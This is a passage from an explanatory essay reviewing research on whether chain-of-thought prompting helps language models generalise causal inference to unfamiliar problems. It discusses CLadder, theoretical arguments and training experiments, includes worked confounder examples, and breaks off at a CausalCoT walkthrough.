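# Whether chain-of-thought prompting lets language models generalise causal inference beyond their training distribution

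## The claim and the terms it depends on

Causal inference means working out what affects what, and by how much. An example is working out whether a drug makes patients recover, rather than just whether patients who took it recovered. Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage, and people increasingly ask them causal questions in fields such as medicine and law. Since at least 2023, researchers have argued about where the right answers come from. A model might apply general rules of inference, or it might have been trained on so many sentences about causes and effects that it can produce a fitting one. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model, by instruction or worked example, to write out reasoning steps before its answer. People often use it when a direct answer, given without written reasoning, is wrong.

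*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, a 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference paper by Dettki, Lake and colleagues, describes a sceptical view that it says a growing number of researchers hold. On this view, current models are "unable to generalize causal ideas beyond their training distribution", "and/or without strong ...", such as chain-of-thought prompting. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples a model was trained on, so the first half of the claim amounts to saying that causal competence stops where the training material stops. The paper cites two 2023 works in support, one by Jin and colleagues and one by Kıcıman and colleagues, but neither matches the claim well.

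### What the two cited papers support

The Jin reference leads to CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions in everyday language, whose correct answers a program works out by formal rules. Jin, Chen and colleagues, in *CLADDER*, concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality", which is a much weaker claim than saying they cannot do it. They also wrote versions of their questions with invented words and absurd causes, so that remembered facts would not help. GPT-4 did about as well on those as on the sensible ones, though its accuracy was low enough everywhere that it had little room to fall. A long structured prompt helped, including on what they call "unseen data". CLadder therefore gives some support to the part of the claim about guidance and hardly any to the part about the training distribution.

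The other reference, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* by Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan, is a stranger choice, because other researchers read it as favourable to the models. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues count it among the "more optimistic perspectives" in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4, cites it as evidence that these models beat earlier methods at finding causal relations and at counterfactual questions. A sceptic can still find some support in it, since Lampinen and colleagues point out that even the optimistic work deals mostly with causal structure that models have memorised. But that doesn't show that models cannot go beyond what they have memorised.

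The strong version has better sources. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argued that models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". In its example, a physicist can infer from measurements that greater altitude lowers temperature, while a language model can pick up the same fact from an encyclopedia article without inferring anything. Lampinen and colleagues quote a blunter line from Willig's group, that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess".

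*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which shares its first author with CLadder, another 2023 paper, comes closest to the claim's wording about training distributions. The researchers gave models a list of correlations among two to six variables and asked whether a stated causal conclusion followed. After further training on such problems, the models did very well on similar ones but much worse when the researchers reworded the conclusions or relabelled the variables. Because the researchers built the training set for the task themselves, "beyond the training distribution" has a definite meaning here. However, the models dated from 2023 or earlier, and after this training they gave only a verdict, without written reasoning.

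The claim is still current. *Causal-Audit* (July 2026) states that reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals is fragile when the prompt or the distribution changes. According to the literature review in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), earlier work commonly concludes that language models "cannot perform genuine causal reasoning". On guidance, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) criticised most methods in *Causality for Large Language Models* for still depending on people to write the right prompt.

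### Two assertions in one sentence

The "and/or" is a problem because it covers positions that make opposite predictions. One is that models fail on unfamiliar causal problems whatever the user does, so chain-of-thought prompting should make no difference on those problems. Another is that models fail on them only because they lack guidance, in which case prompting should make a large difference.

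It helps to separate two assertions:

- (a) Without guidance, language models do not reason causally.
- (b) With chain-of-thought prompting, they do so on unfamiliar material.

Either can be true without the other. If a model fails causal questions when it answers directly, but does well when told to reason step by step, and only on questions that resemble those in a statistics textbook, then (a) is true and (b) is false. If a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its reasoning before answering without being asked, solves unfamiliar problems from the question alone, then (a) is false. Assertion (b) may well still be true, because the model also succeeds with the prompt.

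An experiment that collects only direct answers can provide evidence about (a) but not (b). Dettki and colleagues (2025), for example, told the models to return only a number. Comparing prompts on familiar questions does not test (b) either. To test (b), researchers have to vary both the prompt and the material. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, where they tested direct and step-by-step prompts, each with ordinary and meaningless variable names.

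"Reason causally" is also ambiguous. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or from the question, from "level-2" reasoning, which deduces new causal knowledge. They hold that current models are capable only of level-1 reasoning. The distinction is reasonable, but both kinds of reasoning can produce the same correct answer, so testing it requires problems on which retrieval and deduction would give different answers.

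### One group of patients

Such problems are easy to build. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rate among mild cases is 0.9 with treatment and 0.8 without, and among severe cases it is 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without.

| Group | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
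| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| All treated | 500 | 290 | 0.58 |
| All untreated | 500 | 360 | 0.72 |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points among both mild and severe cases, but the last two rows alone make it look harmful. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and CLadder includes a vaccination question with the same structure.

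A causal graph is a diagram of variables whose arrows run from causes to effects, with no loops. In this example, arrows run from severity to both treatment and recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Treated patients do worse overall because doctors chose the sicker patients for treatment.

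Backdoor adjustment repairs the comparison. It estimates a causal effect by holding fixed a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path between cause and effect. The only such path here runs from treatment back to severity and on to recovery, so holding severity fixed is enough. One takes the recovery rate within each severity group and averages, using the share of each group in the whole population:

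P(recovery | do(treatment)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no treatment)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

The treatment helps by ten percentage points. The misleading 0.58 averages the same two rates, 0.9 and 0.5, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the shares of mild and severe cases among the people doctors chose to treat.

The "do" in these formulas marks an intervention, written do(X = x), which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value. It is part of a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what goes with what, such as the share of treated patients who recover (0.58). Intervention concerns what would follow from an action, such as the share of patients who would recover if doctors treated everyone (0.70). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a given case if something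 had been different. In general, data from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one without further assumptions, which the graph provided for the step from 0.58 to 0.70.

Even the graph may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. If a severely ill patient received the treatment and recovered, the probability that she would have recovered without it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, given the figures. If we also assume that the treatment never prevents a recovery, the probability is exactly 0.8, because 40 of every 100 severe patients would recover untreated, and all 40 must be among the 50 who recover with treatment.

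A collider, unlike a confounder, is a common effect of two variables. Those variables become correlated once the collider's value is known. Recovery is a collider because severity and treatment both affect it. Suppose a coin toss had decided who got the treatment, so that severity and treatment were unrelated. Among the patients who failed to recover, 83% of the treated would be severe cases, compared with 75% of the untreated. For the untreated, the lack of treatment explains part of the failure, leaving less for severity to explain. Psychologists call this "explaining away", and researchers often test both people and models on it.

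Holding a variable fixed removes a false association if the variable is a confounder but creates one if it is a collider. Rules such as "always compare within groups" are therefore unsafe, and a model that has learned only such a rule will eventually fail on some causal graph.

### Four kinds of guidance

The prompt with the least guidance is just "think step by step". In the patient example, it mentions neither severity nor averaging, so any method in the answer has to come from the model. This prompt should best suit researchers who want to know what a model can do on its own. Using it is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has through prompts, examples, tools or reasoning time.

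Worked examples go further by putting one or more solved problems before the question. If a solved problem includes a confounder, the model can reuse the pattern with new numbers, which may be reasoning or copying. Jin and colleagues sensibly made copying harder by showing a solution to one type of causal question and then asking another type.

A prompt can also name the causal method. CausalCoT, the prompt in CLadder, leads the model through six steps: extract the graph, identify the type of question, write it in symbols, collect the figures, derive the formula and calculate. It also suggests which tools to use for the derivation. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) describes a comparable prompt for a different task, with a fixed series of subquestions and worked examples. Success under such a prompt is useful in practice,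 but it is weaker evidence about the model because the user has supplied part of the competence, just as telling someone to adjust for severity removes the one step at which most people go wrong.

Finally, developers can train models to reason, either in general, as with reasoning models, or specifically about causation. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, trained three small models on 66,600 generated causal problems. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model learned to apply causal theorems without explicit instructions. The user of such a model gives no guidance at all, which changes what (a) means. For a typical model of 2023, "without guidance" meant in practice something close to a direct answer. A flagship model of late 2026 writes out its reasoning unasked, and a researcher who wants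 a direct answer has to suppress it, so results from the two periods cannot be pooled.

### Four kinds of shift

"Unfamiliar material" also needs a definition. A distribution shift is a specified difference between the test questions and the training examples, and four such differences matter most for causal problems.

New variable names are the easiest kind of novelty to produce. "Severity" becomes a nonsense word, and the numbers stay the same. CLadder uses words like "zory" and "qixy", and a 2026 study by Dettki and colleagues used strings of ten random characters. Renaming prevents a model from relying on medical facts from its training data, but it doesn't change the form of the problem. A model trained on many textbook cases of Simpson's paradox may still recognise that form under any names.

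Testers can also easily reword a problem, for example by replacing "The treatment causes recovery" with an equivalent phrase. Because the causal content is identical, a change in the model's answers is strong evidence against generalisation, but passing the test shows only that the model does not depend on one phrasing.

Larger or new graphs are harder tests. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, accuracy was close to 100% with two to four variables and dropped with five or six. Longer calculations could explain that drop without any failure of causal understanding. Changing the shape of the graph reveals more about that understanding. For example, every number in the patient table could stay the same while a coin toss decides the treatment and "severity" records the patient's condition three days later, after the treatment has acted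 on it. Severity is then a step on the route from treatment to recovery, and adjusting for it would hide the harm that the treatment does along that route. The raw comparison, 0.58 against 0.72, is now the correct one, and it shows that the treatment does harm. A model that always compares within groups gets the original problem right whatever the names or wording, but gets this one wrong. It is relying on a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

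The last kind of shift is to new question types, as when a model trained on questions about population averages is asked what would have happened to the one recovered patient. Dai and colleagues report this kind separately, with results for 18 question types that their training covered and seven benchmarks that it did not. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) instead sorts shifts into task, length and format, which roughly correspond to new question types, larger graphs and new wording.

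Success under one distribution shift does not imply success under others. If one paper reports that a model generalises to renamed variables and another reports that the same model fails on six-variable graphs, both may be right.

### Why secret training data get in the way

Showing that a question lies beyond a model's training distribution requires knowing that distribution, and for most of the models in this debate only the developer knows it. This makes it hard to rule out contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions, or of others from the same generator, in a model's training data. Jin and colleagues thought it very likely that some of CLadder's ordinary stories were already in the training data, because they had taken the stories from well-known books and papers. *METER* (2026), another causal benchmark, acknowledges in its limitations section that contamination cannot be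 ruled out.

Researchers fall back on publication dates to identify text that a model has not been trained on. Chi and colleagues built questions from news published after 1 January 2024, which was after the stated training cut-off of every model they tested. They also added a statistical test that estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. These steps guard against verbatim copies but don't ensure that the content is new, because a 2024 news story can describe the same kind of chain of events as many earlier stories.

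Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, acknowledge the same limit. They gave a model the name of a dataset and its list of variables and asked for the causal arrows between them. The model reproduced every arrow in Asia, a small graph from a collection dating back to the 1990s, but none in an Alzheimer's graph from a recent study. This is persuasive evidence that Asia is useless as a test of inference. The failure on the Alzheimer's graph is less informative, and the researchers say that such results do not conclusively rule out memorisation.

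Open training data makes the question at least partly answerable. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked models trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, to classify causal statements from medical abstracts. Some of the sentences were in The Pile, and others were too recent to be. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two groups, so it seems that having seen a sentence in training does not necessarily help a model classify it. But these were small, old models that scored near the 25% expected from guessing, and they may have had no skill for familiarity to improve.

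Without access to a model's training data, claims about what lies outside it are partly guesswork. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that models struggle with counterfactual questions because training covers only a "factual" region of all possible questions. That may be true, but people often work out what would have happened otherwise in textbooks, court judgments and match reports, and nobody outside the companies that build the models can count how many of those passages a given model was trained on.

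## Theory and experiments with known training data

Because commercial training data is secret, researchers can either argue from principle about what any model could learn from text, or train small models on data they generated themselves, so that they know exactly what the training data excludes.

### The argument that models only recite

The sceptical argument starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, which formalises the rule that data from one of Pearl's levels cannot settle a question at a higher level without further assumptions. Because a language model never acts on the world while it trains on text, the theorem seems to rule out causal inference at any scale. Models still answer many causal questions correctly, which Zečević and colleagues attribute to a "loop hole" in which the text itself states causal assumptions, such as that altitude lowers temperature.

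Their formal version uses structural causal models, each consisting of a causal graph plus equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and random noise. They call a model "meta" if its variables describe another causal model, so that observing them is enough to answer questions about interventions in that other model. Their example is a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their numbers of Nobel laureates, for which national wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, each country tosses three fair coins, one of which stands for wealth. Chocolate consumption is high if the wealth coin and the second coin land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the wealth coin and the third coin do. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making a country eat more chocolate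 would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. Nobody could work this out from the figures alone, but someone who has read that chocolate does not produce laureates can take the right answer from the overall rate.

From this they conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and reproducing it minimised the training error. They did not prove this. A proof would require identifying the meta models behind the training text and showing that the facts were the best answers by the training objective, which they describe as "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult". Their experiments therefore measure only how often models get causal questions right, and almost any explanation would fit the scores. The abstract's claim that language models "cannot be causal" is much stronger than anything the paper establishes.

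The experiments are still useful because they compare prompts. The researchers asked 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. The chains had up to ten variables, and some questions shuffled the statements or asked about the middle of the chain. Another 15 questions used words instead of letters, including invented ones such as "Quab" and "Blaong". The models were GPT-3, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha), OPT (from Meta) and later GPT-4. The chain-of-thought prompt put up to eight solved questions before the new one. The scores below are for whichever number worked best.

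| Model | Letter chains, direct answer | Letter chains, worked examples | Word chains, direct answer | Word chains, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45% | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| Luminous | 50% | 75% | 47% | 60% |
| OPT | 20% | 80% | 27% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | – | 87% | 100% |

Several of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that always answered yes would score 75% on the letter chains, which matches Luminous's score and is one question short of OPT's, and the researchers saw both models give the same answer regardless of the question. GPT-4 may have trained on the letter chains, since an earlier version of the paper was already online. GPT-3's rise from 45% to 100% still looks like a real effect of the prompt, though an inflated one, because the researchers picked the best prompt using the same 20 questions.

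Zečević and colleagues don't accept correct answers as evidence of understanding when the model has seen solved examples, because the model may only be copying them. They also say that a proper test would have to exclude all chain-of-thought prompting. That doesn't follow, because an instruction to think step by step contains no solution to copy.

The results also count against the idea that models only recite facts. The training data is unlikely to have contained causal facts about invented things, yet GPT-4 answered all six invented-word questions correctly without examples. A defender of the conjecture could plausibly reply that GPT-4 had learned the general pattern "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z" from its training text. But that reply is about learned rules rather than recited facts, and applying a learned rule to new words is part of what people usually mean by reasoning.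 The reasoning here is very easy, though, because the questions supply every causal link and none of them involves a confounder.

A small example in the same paper shows why a wrong direct answer is poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. GPT-3 chose the metal when asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. When the prompt instead attributed that answer to most people and ended with "but in reality", GPT-3 continued that they weigh the same, although the new wording contained no information about weight.

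### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues reply to the sceptics by distinguishing passive learning, in which the learner has no say in what data it receives, from learning from observational data, which nobody intervened to produce. A language model learns passively from text, but much of that text describes interventions, from clinical trials to a programmer changing one line at a time to find a bug. They point out that the results in a scientific paper "do not become observational if we read the paper".

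So far this is consistent with the "loop hole", since a model could still be limited to the results it has read. They also argue that a passive learner can acquire a method for discovering new causal facts. Suppose a system's causal graph has a finite number of variables, and the learner can perform interventions do(X = x) on the system. The training data consist of expert demonstrations on many different graphs. In each one, the expert sets every variable in turn, observes what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal, such as maximising one variable.

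The experimenting phase is easy to imitate because the routine is the same every time. On a new graph, that routine produces new results, which give the learner all the information it needs to choose the best action. The learner must then map its record of experiments to a decision, and no theorem rules out learning such a mapping from examples. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't apply because the learner has by then collected its own interventional data.

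This is an argument about what is possible. It assumes that the demonstrations include interventions and that the learner can intervene when tested. It also assumes that the trained network will carry out the routine on unfamiliar graphs and interpret unfamiliar results correctly, which only an experiment can check.

The researchers tested this with five variables, A to E. In each episode, a program drew a new causal graph with new strengths for its arrows. The agent, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and see the effects. It then had to make a named variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. In all the training graphs, D had no effect on E, directly or through other variables, although a common cause could make them correlate. In the test graphs, D was the strongest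 influence on E, and the agent had to discover this and use it.

The agent did so, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules. Two of those rules used only correlations, and the other two repeated or reversed whichever earlier action had looked best. This shift is harder than renaming variables, because the agent had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, nothing in its design marked the variables as interchangeable, and in training acting on D had never helped to raise E. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered in any episode, the agent also learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations that were absent from training.

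In follow-up experiments, this success depended on both experimentation and varied training data. When the researchers replaced the experimenting phase with one in which the agent could only watch, it performed much worse, even on familiar kinds of graph. When they reduced the number of graph structures in the training set from 1,277 to 428, the agent still generalised, but less well. With 195, it did poorly on the test graphs. Results from the smallest set alone would have wrongly suggested that passive learners cannot generalise causal strategies.

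The agent was not a language model and wrote no reasoning, so the experiment refutes a general argument about passive learning but does not test chain-of-thought prompting. A second experiment tested it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) trained only to predict text. Chinchilla played a game in which either colour, shape or texture determined the reward, but it was not told which. In each of three trials it saw three identical objects, changed one feature of one object, and learned whether choosing that object earned a reward. It then had to pick from three objects, one with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture.

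The prompt contained four complete games played by an expert, in which the rewarded feature was always one of two kinds, such as colour or shape. In the test game it was the third kind. When the four games included only actions and results, Chinchilla had some success in new games with the familiar features but failed to apply the strategy to the new one. When they also included a short explanation after each trial and a line of reasoning before the final choice, it did apply the strategy to the new feature, whichever one the researchers had held back. Explanations or reasoning alone helped somewhat, but the two together were more reliable. Adding a fourth object to the final choice lowered accuracy somewhat, but it stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing.

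The experimental setup helped Chinchilla a lot. For each condition, the researchers tested ten candidate prompts on 20 practice games with the familiar features and kept the best. The expert also tested colour, shape and texture in the same order every time. When the researchers used an expert who stopped experimenting after finding the answer, Chinchilla did far worse with texture as the new feature, probably because the example games no longer showed anyone testing texture.

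The experiment gives limited support to both (a) and (b). Chinchilla did not generalise without guidance, but it did when the prompt included written reasoning. That guidance was strong, however, because the examples demonstrated the whole method. The new feature was also new only relative to those four games, since Chinchilla's huge training corpus contains a great deal about colours, shapes and textures. And the causal problem is about as simple as one can be, with three candidate causes and unconfounded experiments.

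### Steps that connect familiar facts

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests that writing out steps helps a model, even though it provides no new data, because training data are local, meaning that any one document covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's article on France names Paris as the capital, and its article on Paris describes the city's climate, but the article on France probably doesn't. A model that directly answers a question about the climate of France's capital has to relate two things it has rarely seen together. If it first writes "Paris", it can use two connections it has seen often.

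The same idea works for probabilities. If A is related to C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A learner that has seen A with B, and B with C, can calculate how A relates to C without ever having seen them together.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that an idealised learner benefits from reasoning through intermediate variables. They assume that the variables form a single chain, that the training data show only neighbouring pairs, and that the learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards equal probabilities for all values. For neighbours, the learner's estimate is a mixture of the true probability and an equal probability for every value. For variables that never appeared together in training, only the penalty affects the direct estimate, so the learner gives every value the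 same probability.

Suppose A, B and C each have two possible values, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. C then matches A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the learner's estimates give 90% weight to the true probability and 10% to a guess of 0.5, it puts each link at 0.86. Going through B gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76, slightly below the true value, while the direct answer is 0.5. The researchers call the advantage of going through B over answering directly the "reasoning gap".

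They then looked for the gap in small language models trained from scratch. Each model learned from a million samples of a network with 100 variables, and the researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing together in a sample. They asked each model for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other, either directly or after it had generated values for other variables it chose itself, averaged over ten attempts. When the samples covered small neighbourhoods of the network, the intermediate steps made the estimates much more accurate. Steps the models chose worked about as well as ideal steps supplied by the researchers, but irrelevant steps did not help.

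The benefit disappeared when the training data had a different structure. If each sample included nearly all the variables, writing steps made no substantial difference. If the variables in a sample came from neighbourhoods of a different network, and so were largely unrelated, the models never reliably learned the links that the steps would have combined. Steps were also unnecessary for related pairs that the models had seen together, since their direct answers were already close to perfect. On this account, chain-of-thought prompting should help most with questions that combine familiar facts in an unfamiliar way, a modest form of generalisation beyond the training data.

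The networks in the experiment have the same form as causal graphs, but the questions were all about association. In the patient example, a model that connected its observations perfectly in this way would still answer 0.58 if the question was about giving everyone the treatment, when the correct answer is 0.70. Steps can help a model combine the numbers, but this theory doesn't explain how it would find the weights that a causal question requires. The researchers also say their findings apply best to prompts without worked examples.

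### Examples as evidence about the task

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each worked example in a prompt as evidence about which task the user has in mind. In one illustration, the prompt says that the US has dialling code 1, so the answer is 2. From examples like this, a model has to infer that the task is to double a country's dialling code, and then answer 162 for Japan, whose code is 81.

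In their theory, a model comes out of pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text) with a prior probability for every task it has met there. The examples in the prompt make some tasks more probable and others less, and the model averages over what remains:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | prompt).

Hu and colleagues proved that the error of such a model is at most the sum of two parts. The prompting error comes from uncertainty about the task, and the pretraining error comes from what the model learned badly in the first place. With a finite number of possible tasks, their limit on the prompting error is proportional to

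e^(−λn) / √π.

Here n is the number of examples, λ measures how clearly an example distinguishes the right task from the wrong ones, and π is the prior probability of the right task. If λ is 0.5, six more examples reduce the limit by a factor of about 20. Adding examples does not change the pretraining error, which depends on the amount of pretraining data and the capacity of the network.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Each pretraining document must be a series of independently drawn solved examples of a single task, which describes very little real text. The tasks must be clearly distinguishable, and the new question must resemble questions that could have appeared in pretraining. The most important assumption for the claim about generalisation is that π is greater than zero, which means pretraining must have covered the task.

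If the method is missing from pretraining, π is zero and the formula no longer gives any limit. A Bayesian learner multiplies each task's prior probability by the likelihood of the examples under that task, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero however many examples the learner sees. More examples would only make it more confident in whichever familiar task fits them best. A model whose training data included many raw comparisons between groups, but no adjustment for a confounder, would settle on something like a raw comparison however many adjusted solutions the user showed it.

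This conclusion is about ideal Bayesian learners, and language models may not be close to that ideal, so its apparent support for the sceptics may not carry over to them. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-3.5 violates a condition that every Bayesian learner must satisfy. Their theory also treats two methods as equivalent if they always give the same answers, so a model could do without backdoor adjustment if it had learned another method that gives the same results. The theory also does not specify what counts as one task. If adjusting for a confounder is a task in its own right, a model that has not seen it in training cannot do it. But if a model can build the adjustment from familiar operations, such as splitting a population into groups and taking a weighted average, pretraining covers far more methods than those it explicitly names.

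Hu and colleagues also show that the content of the steps matters. In their theory, examples with steps do at least as well as examples without them on average over tasks, but not necessarily on each task. They asked GPT-4 to add or subtract cities, where each city stood for its longitude, so that Paris plus Beijing was 118. GPT-4 solved 59.5% of 200 problems when its ten examples gave only answers, 81.5% when they included the relevant steps, and 2.5% when the steps were true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations. The task is not causal, but a causal prompt that directs attention to the wrong variables could plausibly reduce accuracy in a similar way.

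### Two studies of training on written steps

Two studies, neither of which uses causal tasks, seem to disagree on whether models can assemble new methods from familiar operations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* calls written reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, report that detailed steps in the training data greatly improve performance under distribution shift.

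The *Mirage* experiments use short strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying both to APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN. The researchers trained models to write the intermediate string before the answer. The models were right every time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. In one test, the training data covered three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations, and the models got 0.01% right on the fourth.

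In that test, the models always produced the correct intermediate string but then went wrong on the last operation, apparently because they continued as they had for the most similar pair in training. When the researchers trained models on the two operations in one order and tested them on the reverse order, all the answers were correct but all the intermediate strings were wrong, so scoring only the answers would have shown perfect generalisation. The models could write out the familiar sequence and still reach the right answer because these two operations give the same result in either order.

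Models trained only on four-letter strings also got every three- and five-letter string wrong, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

Wang and colleagues used different tasks. In one, the model finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, where a subsequence can skip numbers. In another, it counts the ways to reach a position in moves of one, two or three places without landing on forbidden positions. In a third, it recovers equations from a set of values and applies them to new values. They trained some models on questions and answers alone, and others on solutions in which each step restates the relevant inputs and the result so far.

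| Task | Answers only, familiar sizes | Answers only, new sizes | With steps, familiar sizes | With steps, new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing sequence | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Counting routes | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The scores are proportions of correct answers, and the models trained with steps also had to get intermediate results right. Even with 10 million training examples, models trained without steps got only about 30% right at new sizes on these two tasks. Performance on new sizes also got worse when the researchers randomly removed half or more of the steps from the solutions.

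The two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because they asked for different kinds of generalisation.

| | *Mirage* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained from scratch | 62,000 to 3 billion parameters | Six-layer transformers |
| Lengths in training | 4 | 4 and 16, or 20 and 40 |
| Lengths in the test | 2, 3, 5 and 6 | 10, or 30 |
| New combinations of operations | Yes | No |
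| Comparison with training on answers alone | No | Yes |

Wang and colleagues tested lengths between two lengths seen in training, and the correct procedure repeated the same kind of step throughout. The *Mirage* models had seen only one length, so nothing in their training indicated that length could vary. When the *Mirage* researchers packed the training strings together so that the models saw a range of lengths, performance on new lengths improved, which fits the results of Wang and colleagues well. The test of new combinations was similarly severe, because training on three pairs of operations does little to make a network learn each operation as a separate, reusable unit. The five-variable agent also generalised poorly when its training included too few graphs.

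Model size is a less convincing explanation for the difference. The *Mirage* results hardly changed between the smallest and largest models trained from scratch, and two pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters failed in much the same way after fine-tuning on the letter tasks. But even the largest of these is small by 2026 standards, and developers also train current flagship models with rewards for correct answers, which neither study did.

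The *Mirage* paper also includes a theorem, but it doesn't settle whether models can generalise beyond their training distribution. It limits the error on test questions to the sum of the training error, a small allowance for chance, and 2BΔ. B is the largest possible error on a question, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the test questions could have appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem is compatible with anything from complete failure to perfect success. The theorem applies equally to the sequences of ten numbers in the other study, where models trained on steps scored 0.75.

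In both studies the researchers trained the models on thousands of correct solutions in a fixed notation. The results show how much written reasoning can depend on the solutions a model has trained on. Chain-of-thought prompting, however, leaves the model unchanged and relies on what it has already learned. The gain from 0.14 to 0.75 is therefore not an estimate of what "think step by step" would add, and the collapse to 0.01% does not show that a prompt would fail with a model whose training was more varied.

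In the *Mirage* experiments, models quickly learned the unseen combination when about 15 in every 100,000 further training examples came from it. If large models behave similarly, a small number of solved confounding problems in the training text could determine whether a causal question counts as familiar.

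## Prompt comparisons on formal causal questions

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can still test the model on the same questions with different prompts. Any difference in the scores then comes from the prompts or from chance. Formal causal questions suit this comparison well because they include the causal graph and the numbers needed to solve them.

### How CLadder builds a question

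CLadder has become a standard source of such questions. The program that Jin and colleagues wrote first picks one of ten small causal graphs, with three or four variables each, which they collected from textbooks and papers on causal inference. It then picks one of ten question types from the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy:

- **Association:** how likely an outcome is overall, how likely it is given another fact, and explaining away.
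- **Intervention:** the average effect of a treatment, whether to adjust for a given variable, and the false correlation that comes from holding a collider fixed.
- **Counterfactuals:** what would have happened in a given case, how a treatment changed things for the people who received it, and how much of an effect does or doesn't pass through an intermediate variable.

Every variable has two values, such as recovering or not recovering. The program assigns probabilities, derives a formula for the answer from Pearl's rules, and calculates whether the answer is yes or no. It then adds a story that is sensible, absurd or built on invented words, and uses sentence templates to put everything into English. The answer is yes for half of the questions. An expert who tried 50 randomly chosen questions got 82% right.

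Each CLadder question contains the graph and the numbers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a causal inference that someone has already set up. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that it therefore doesn't test whether the model can judge if the evidence supports a causal conclusion.

### CausalCoT on one question

In the paper's main example, some people are vulnerable to a disease. Vulnerability affects both whether they get vaccinated and whether they die, and vaccination also affects whether they die. Half of the population is vulnerable, and the death rates are:

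| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 4% | 7% |
| Not vulnerable | 1% | 5.8% |

The question is whether vaccination increases the likelihood of death. It also gives overall death rates of 5% for vaccinated and 4.5% for unvaccinated people, which are meant to mislead. These rates are impossible, since no mixture of 4% and 1% averages 5%, but the solution doesn't use them.

CausalCoT adds six instructions after the question. A correct response would go as follows:

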